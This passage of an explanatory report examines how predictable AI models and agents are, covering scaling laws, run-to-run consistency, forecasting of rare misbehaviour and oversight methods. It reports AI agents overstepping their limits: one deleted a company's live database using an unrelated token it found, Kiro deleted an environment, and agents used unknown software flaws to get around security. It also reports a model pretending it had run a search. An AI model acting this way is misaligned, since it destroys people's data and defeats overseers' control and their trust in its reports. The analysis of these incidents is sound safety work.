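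These comparisons vary the structure or the model, so they do not show whether a team of agents is less predictable than people or a written program doing the same work. They do suggest that some team behaviour is predictable. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance among combinations not used to fit it, but it picked the best structure 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes a more direct method, which is to measure how each agent responds to wrong information and then calculate from the connections between agents how far an error will spread.

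## Do larger AI models behave more predictably than smaller ones?

A more capable model may improve a team of agents without being easier to predict. As language models have grown, their average performance in training has followed simple formulas, but developers have struggled to predict what a new model will do on a particular task.

### A formula for the average

A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The most widely used formula, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), has the form

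L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from smaller models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, since no one can predict every next word with certainty. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of weights by ten halves the second term. The third term stays the same, so adding weights eventually lowers the loss very little without more text.

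*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes the fit as remarkably consistent over several orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it.

Larger models are also less sensitive to their training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights, all tiny by current standards, and tried many combinations of settings for each size. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss for the smallest models, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million weights. The researchers could not see a scaling law with only four combinations per size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

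### Sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model can have a predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. One of their examples is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

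Developers get no warning from the loss because it averages over every kind of text. If one fragment in a million belongs to the answer to such a sum, and the loss on those fragments falls by 5, the overall loss falls by only 0.000005, which a developer would not notice.

Developers can also miss an ability because nobody has tried the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

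*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these sudden jumps in ability might come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each part right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, and the parts are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. In such cases, accuracy on each part improves steadily, so a developer could forecast the jump in the overall score by tracking it.

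This doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer, which can increase gradually, and still found that performance rose sharply only after the loss fell below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that even on a continuous scale, a jump can matter in practice if it lifts a model above a baseline.

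Chance may also be part of the explanation. In experiments with toy models and partly reset language models, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the same training recipe could produce a steady trend with one random seed and a sudden jump with another. The probability of learning a skill may rise smoothly with model size, even though each model either learns it or does not. A developer who can afford to train only one large model might then be unable to predict whether it will learn the skill, even if they know the probability.

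### Forecasting abilities now

Forecasts for individual tasks are still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The trend could also change with details such as the number of answer choices. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one group's models but improved steadily in another's. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

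Broader forecasts are more accurate. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of computation in initial training. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2% of what they expected, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. *BRIDGE* (2026) measured the length of tasks by how long a person would need, and found that the length at which leading models succeed half the time has doubled about every six months.

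Outsiders often lack the data for such forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found no estimate of training computation for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in its sample. Forecasts also depend on the test used. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task each model can complete, and it has revised its method. Based on seven systems measured with both versions, a tenfold difference between two models under the old method corresponds to about a 16-fold difference under the new one, with a plausible range of 10 to 25.

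### Accuracy is not consistency

Suppose the payment company tries out two AI agents that investigate suspicious purchases and decide whether each one is fraudulent. Both are right 80% of the time. Agent A always gets the same fifth of the cases wrong, perhaps those involving foreign-language receipts. Agent B has a 20% chance of getting any case wrong, each time it tries. The company runs every case five times:

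| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Right on all five runs | 80% | 33% (0.8⁵) |
| Majority of five runs is right | 80% | 94% |

Agent A's failures are easier to foresee, because investigators can learn which cases it gets wrong and handle those themselves. The company can more easily reduce Agent B's failures by running it several times on each case and using the most common answer.

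Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and ran each task five times. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

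(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also covered abilities such as coping with reworded instructions, improved only a little over the two years. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks.

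Larger models were generally better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and at coping with faults and rewording. But smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute to this result, because it gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that fails a task every time. A larger model that solves the same task half the time scores 0, even though it is more useful.

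### Do larger models make more random errors?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both of the company's agents have an average squared error of 0.20. All of Agent A's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. Agent B averages 0.8 on every case, which gives a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%.

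The researchers tested models on science, general-knowledge and safety questions and on programming tasks, usually sampling at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, long ones were about as accurate as short ones but noticeably more incoherent, so the pattern isn't explained only by harder questions taking longer.

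The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, the larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when its answers vary less. If a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an incoherence of 50%, though its variance is half as large. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, even on the hardest questions. Someone using them would be surprised less often, but would find it harder to see a pattern in the remaining failures.

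Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that their tasks had clear, correct goals. If developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could dominate, because a more capable model would pursue that goal more reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number, as theory predicts. Averaging works for answering questions, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually can't undo it and try again.

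### Why the same input can give different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely fragments, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that an operator can also make the random choices repeatable by fixing the seed of the random number generator.

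Outputs can still differ at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers process several users' requests in a batch. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

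Such a difference would normally affect only a distant decimal place in a scoring network's output, but in a language model it can change which of two almost equally likely fragments is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that these differences are especially large in models that reason at length, and that changing the number or type of processors can also cause them.

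Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) suggested that such slowdowns might explain why operators mostly used repeatable processing for debugging and verification. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer method in *Detent* that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal processing. The older repeatable modes they tested took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

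The batching effect comes from code that people wrote for speed, not from learning. Removing it helps an investigator replay a failure but does little to help her predict one. With a fixed seed and a repeatable server, Agent B would always make the same mistakes on the same cases, but the company would still have to run it to find out what they were. A slightly reworded case might also get a different answer.

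### Forecasting rare behaviour

When outputs vary, a harmless answer in testing doesn't show that a request is safe. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A test with 1,000 such requests would probably produce no harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from small tests. For each request, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate p from the model's own probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. They then convert p into a score,

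ψ = −log(−log p).

The riskiest request's score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests produces the behaviour about once in 200,000 attempts, a score of about −2.5, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,600, a score of about −2.0. Extending the line to 100,000 requests gives a score of −1.0, or about once in 15 attempts.

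The method used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, such as obtaining instructions for dangerous substances, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is precise enough to warn a developer, but not to give an exact failure rate. The test requests and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

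OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write a new one. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers and later compared them with the rates in actual use. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

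Much of that correlation may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where developers most need a forecast.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

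Even a simulation that perfectly copied the live service would probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but would occur about ten times, on average, in 100 million live conversations.

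## Do AI agents that run computer systems fail differently from scripts and people?

A user may notice and ignore a chatbot's rare bad answer, but an AI agent with permission to change a running computer system can act on its own bad answer, for example by deleting a database. Scripts and engineers also make such changes and cause outages. *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) reported that an automated program at Amazon started a failure that disrupted Netflix, Disney's amusement parks and robot vacuum cleaners. Conventional software also caused the AWS outage of October 2025.

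An outage involving an agent therefore does not by itself show that agents fail differently. A fairer test is whether a script or a person with the same task and permissions would have done the same thing. It also matters whether the people in charge could have foreseen the action. They may know that an agent will eventually break something, but not what it will break.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that lets customers track their cloud spending, failed in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment",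 meaning the setup in which the software ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

The newspaper's sources also described an incident with another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. In both cases the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

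In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. The company denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event was elsewhere in Amazon.

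The two accounts differ more on which cause matters than on what happened. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

A script with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Engineers often use scripts to delete and rebuild test environments, and one could run on the wrong environment. But someone would have written the deletion into the script, and a colleague could have read it before the script ran. The engineers gave Kiro a task, and the agent chose how to do it.

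Gizmodo accepts Amazon's point that a person could also have deleted the environment, but replies that no person did so in this case. It is hard to say how likely an engineer would have been to choose deletion, because neither Amazon nor The Decoder describes the problem Kiro was working on. Deleting and rebuilding a broken environment can be sensible if nobody is using it.

The employee who called the outages foreseeable probably meant the general risk of giving an agent wide permissions and no reviewer. Giving a person the same freedom is also risky. After the outage, AWS required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the new rule is consistent with either explanation, although The Decoder thinks it casts doubt on the claim of simple user error.

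### The PocketOS deletion

The next case is better documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider published detailed accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, and it kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

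1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials, and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups on the same volume disappeared as well.

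The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, treated the agent's request exactly like one from a script. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The token also gave access to the whole account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right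 choice obvious.

Railway had put its protection where it expected people to make decisions. Scripts needed it less because someone had chosen their commands in advance. The agent decided what to do on the spot, as a person would, but sent its command through the interface meant for scripts.

A script for managing domains would not have deleted the volume or searched other files for a token, though a person might have. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but engineers do sometimes mistake a live system for a test one. It is harder to imagine an engineer responding to a credential problem by using an unrelated token and deleting a volume without asking anyone.

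Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule it quoted to him forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the wording did not strictly cover a storage volume. Most engineers would have understood that a ban on irreversible changes to code applied at least as strongly to the customers' data.

More generally, Abdelwahab says that agents work faster than people and that what they do is less closely tied to what someone asked for. He says a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He gives no figures, and Railway has an interest in how people divide the blame, but his description fits this case.

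Nobody at PocketOS could reasonably have predicted this particular deletion, partly because Crane did not know that the domain token could delete anything. The general risk was easier to foresee. Crane lists earlier cases, including one from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had told it not to run anything.

### Wrong advice and unexpected methods

In other incidents the agent only gives advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious failures of Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026. Amazon says that in one of them an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer who found the same page through an ordinary search could easily have made the same mistake, although she might have noticed how old the page was. The incident is therefore weak evidence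 that agents fail differently from people.

It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to count such cases. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. But an internal document prepared for a meeting had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to a later Fortune article (2026) that cites CNBC.

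In a 2026 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI described AI agents whose behaviour led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, discusses the talk in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He was struck less by the agents' mistakes than by how they pursued their goals in ways a person would not. He compares them to a colleague who uses previously unknown software flaws to get past the company's security, just to finish a piece of work.

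An ordinary script would not have improvised like this, and an employee doing routine work almost certainly would not have either, though a skilled attacker might have. The case also shows a weakness in the test, which depends on permissions limiting what the agent, the script and the person can each do. If an agent can get around those limits, a list of its permissions is not a complete list of what it might do.

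### What the incident collections count

A few striking cases cannot show how often agents fail. Public collections contain more cases, but many of their entries come from press reports. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* is more careful and includes Amazon's objections. Both collections depend on what journalists find interesting. If a script had interrupted a cost-tracking service in one region and no customer had asked about it, journalists might not have reported it.

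The largest collections count failures of the services that supply AI, rather than failures of AI agents. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) assembled the AI Incident and Disruption Archive, which covers 30 providers of AI and related infrastructure from January 2025 to October 2026. Some outages appeared more than once in the records, and one Chinese provider opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage. After merging such duplicates, Wu counted 5,868 incidents.

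For outages that affected developers who use AI models, the stated causes were:

| Stated cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Failure of a cloud service that the provider depends on | 27% |
| Deployment or configuration change | 20% |
| Too much demand | 19% |
| Software bug | 15% |
| Network routing | 14% |

These shares describe only the outages that someone explained, and 95% of the vendors' status reports give no root cause. The unexplained outages could have a different mix of causes, because providers may find some kinds of failure easier or less embarrassing to explain.

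*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and processes requests, and about 40% of these failures were timeouts. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines, caused about 20% of the incidents. The rest came from badly configured models or operational problems such as missing alerts. About 96% affected only one endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model.

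These are mostly familiar problems of large computer services. Neither study has a category for harmful decisions by an AI agent, although an agent could have made some of the configuration changes. An AI service's reliability is also separate from whether its actions are harmful, since a perfectly reliable service could still delete a company's database.

The two kinds of failure also affect other systems differently. Wu studied automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, many of whom seem to write their programs with AI tools. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer accounts released new trading programs, but programs already in use traded as normal because they didn't need the AI service to run. A company that relied on an agent to keep its systems working would lose that agent during an outage.

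AI can also contribute to an outage by adding traffic, without itself failing or deciding anything. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* describes an outage of more than seven hours at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Monthly commits, or saved sets of changes, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April 2026, and one component could not handle the traffic. Engadget connects the growth to AI-written code, though GitHub's figures do not separate it from code written by people. In Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, Hochstein had already cited this kind of overload as a reason not to expect AI to make software more reliable.

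None of these collections compares agents with scripts or engineers. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but testing that claim requires knowing how many changes agents, scripts and engineers each made, and how many caused an outage. Suppose engineers cause one outage per 10,000 changes and agents cause two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would need records of about 235,000 changes by each group, with about 24 outages expected from the engineers and 47 from the agents.

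Even those records could be misleading if engineers gave agents only the easy jobs, or wider permissions than a new employee would get. Assigning similar jobs to agents and engineers at random would solve this. The company should also compare how much damage the outages did and how long they lasted, because agents could make fewer but worse mistakes.

### Agents that repair systems

Agents' failures matter more if agents also respond to outages. Software engineers usually take turns being on call, so an automatic alert can wake them at night. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first. Companies limit alerts because human attention is scarce, so they ignore small warning signs. With agents, a company that now runs fifty checks could run thousands, and might notice that its slowest requests have become 3% slower before anyone complains.

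In Tane's plan, the agent closes false alarms, investigates real problems and fixes what it can. It gathers the evidence before calling an engineer, and calls one only when a problem is new. It also checks each proposed software change for possible harm before the change goes live. Tane is building a product for this purpose and gives no failure rates. He suggests a small experiment in which a team lets an agent with read-only access diagnose the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed.

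Anthropic already uses an agent in a similar way for the system that builds and tests its software. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recalls getting a message at 10 pm that about 44 tests were not running. He asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new setting that morning. Finding this himself would once have taken an hour's work. This is a single success reported by the company that sells the model, and a person was involved from the start.

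Hochstein answered Tane the next day. He expects some teams to follow the advice and the agents to fix many problems, but he worries about the rare problem that an agent can't fix. An agent that can deal with many different faults has to be complex, so adding it makes the whole system more complex and harder to reason about. It also needs permission to make repairs without asking. Tane assumes that an agent facing something new will call a person, but Hochstein thinks it may try a repair that makes things worse, then try another. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it is still making changes.

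He doubts that better models will remove the danger. People can usually anticipate what their colleagues will do, but he expects more capable agents to behave in more complex ways without becoming more like people.

Automation can also make an emergency worse without AI. Hochstein's examples include the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved conventional software. When a conventional safeguard made the October 2025 outage worse, AWS engineers could at least find out what rule it was following. An agent might try something different each time, which would make its next action harder to predict.

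Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent may do without an engineer's approval. Tane wants many investigations to end with a proposed fix that an engineer accepts or rejects, so failed repairs could not pile up unnoticed in those cases. But his plan also allows automatic fixes, and for those it matters whether the agent can recognize a problem it can't solve. The PocketOS agent met an unexpected obstacle and did not ask for help. That is one case, and Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, so we can't use either to estimate how often a repair agent would fail to call for help in time.

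### Blaming one component

If such an accident does happen, people will be tempted to blame only the agent. Hochstein had warned against this kind of explanation three years earlier in Surfing Complexity's *Missing the forest for the trees* (2023), which quotes the safety researcher David Woods on the component substitution fallacy. Every organisation has limited time and money, so some of its components will always have weaknesses, and an accident will expose a few of them. The fallacy is to treat those weaknesses as the explanation and overlook the interactions and decisions that made them matter.

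The Kiro outage apparently required the agent's action, the access permissions and the lack of a second approval, though headlines blamed the agent and Amazon blamed the permissions. At PocketOS, the data would have been safe if the agent had asked first, if the token had covered only domains, or if the API had allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Comparing the agent with a script or a person can show that its decision was one of the causes, but not that it was the main one.

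The Microsoft figures have a similar limitation. When an incident had several causes, the engineers assigned it to whichever cause appeared first in the written summary. This makes the categories consistent, but it hides how often two or more weaknesses had to combine to produce an incident.

Hochstein adds that repairing a component can create new interactions. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. The delay would have saved PocketOS's database, but it could also surprise a customer whose old script assumes that a deleted volume is gone immediately.

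## What does this mean for oversight?

Railway's engineers could extend the 48-hour delay on deletions without knowing why the agent had deleted PocketOS's database. Many ways of overseeing a complex system likewise don't require knowing why a component acted as it did. Methods that require someone to read a component, or to state in advance what it should do, are weakened most when a learned component replaces one written by programmers.

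### What each method requires

| Method | What people need to know | Does it work for a learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Which actions could do serious harm | Yes |
| Limits on outputs | Which outputs are clearly unacceptable | Yes |
| Staged release | How to recognise and count failures | Yes, but very rare failures may not appear |
| Automatic halt | Which measurements are signs of trouble | Yes, if stopping is safe |
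| Tested fallback | That the replacement still works | Yes |
| Incident reporting | What happened, and under what conditions | Yes, though the cause may remain unclear |
| Code review | What the code should do and how it does it | Only for the written code around the component |
| Proof | An exact statement of the property to prove | For narrow properties of fairly small networks |
| Reasons for affected people | Why the component gave this output | Partly |

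Engineers can set limits on a system's outputs by specifying only a small part of its correct behavior. The payment company knows that refusing 5% of all purchases within ten minutes is almost certainly a mistake, even though it can't specify in advance which purchases are fraudulent. If the system stopped acting on refusals above that level, this might limit the damage from a fault like the overloaded device service. An engineer could write the limit without looking inside the network.

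In a staged release, the company first uses the new model on a small share of purchases. If 100,000 purchases produce no serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 100,000, since at that rate the chance of seeing no errors would be e^−3, or about 5%. The calculation, which is the same for written rules, assumes that errors are independent and that later purchases resemble the first ones, though thieves may try to make later purchases different.

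A futures exchange can pause for five seconds with little disruption, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs something else to take over. The payment company could keep its 40 rules as a fallback, but investigators would have to keep updating them and regularly test them on real purchases. Otherwise the company might find during an emergency that the rules catch only old kinds of fraud.

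These methods limit the damage from a failure but don't explain why it happened. An engineer who wants to rule out the failure, or a customer who wants to challenge a refusal, needs that explanation.

### A cockpit adviser becomes a neural network

Aircraft certification shows which checks still apply when a neural network replaces conventional software. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network in its program that recommends efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the company and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on evidence for approving the new version. Cofer works for Collins.

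For conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and run tests that exercise all of the code. A neural network disrupts all three steps. Its detailed behaviour comes from training data instead of written requirements, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Measuring test coverage shows which written rules the tests never triggered, but it is almost useless for a network, because nearly every input uses every unit to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

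Engineers can still use other checks. They can test the network on data kept out of training, keep the approved version from changing, and confirm that the aircraft's computer reproduces the trained network's results. Pilots can still ignore the advice. Collins also supplied evidence that a conventional program would not need, including where the training data came from, how the network was trained and the conditions in which it should operate. Collins probably had one advantage over the payment company, because the old algorithm could supply correct answers for as many test cases as the engineers wanted.

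Regulators require more evidence where a failure would be more serious. They use levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The altitude adviser is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that European regulators would not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft international standard whose first version is likewise limited to level C and below, and to models that do not keep learning in use. Regulators have therefore accepted the loss of some checks where failures matter less, but not yet where a failure could bring down an aircraft.

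Checking every output can also reduce how much overseers need to understand about the component. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggests that AI tools used by aviation organisations may need no approval of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs (EASA 2026). Such checking is practical for a tool that drafts a maintenance plan, but not for one that makes thousands of decisions a second.

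### Accidents in which no component fails

Even perfect checks on each component would not make the whole system safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a method of safety analysis on this point. One of her best-known examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that sensors had probably registered a jolt as the landing legs unfolded, and that the software had treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The jolt was normal for the legs, and the software met its written requirements.

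Leveson's method starts with the losses that people want to avoid and works backwards. For the payment company, it might go like this:

1. The loss is that honest customers cannot pay.
2. A hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to the loss, is that missing information reaches the fraud check as if it were a fact.
3. A control is to mark the information as missing and send those purchases to a different check.
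4. The analyst then asks how the control itself could go wrong. It could fail to act when needed, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong time.

In the example of the overloaded device service, both components did what they were built or trained to do. Leveson's method could reveal this hazard without anyone interpreting the network's weights. But the analyst has to think of the hazard, and a learned component may respond to its inputs in ways that she does not consider.

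*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. In fraud screening, it is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent purchase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Kroll and colleagues criticize developers for treating good results on such measures as evidence of safety, because the results describe one component and safety is a property of the whole system.

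One of their examples is a model that US healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem, and a simple formula based on costs would have had the same problem.

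Many disasters have been traced to organisations rather than to components that nobody understood. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. More transparency would not have helped much, because the bank already had the warning.

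Kroll and colleagues' positive example is site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. This works both for components that people programmed and for those that learned from data. But it works only if managers respect the budget, and some harms, such as deaths, should not have one.

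Like Perrow's case studies, those of Kroll and colleagues include no comparison with similar organisations that avoided disaster. The cases are also open to interpretation. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as an accident in which components worked as their designers had imagined, whereas Perrow did not count it as a system accident. Kroll and colleagues make a good case that AI needs the same organisational safeguards as other technologies, but they do not rule out additional hazards from learned components. The climate networks that passed their own tests and then crashed the model suggest that learned components can create such hazards.

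### How much can a supervisor control?

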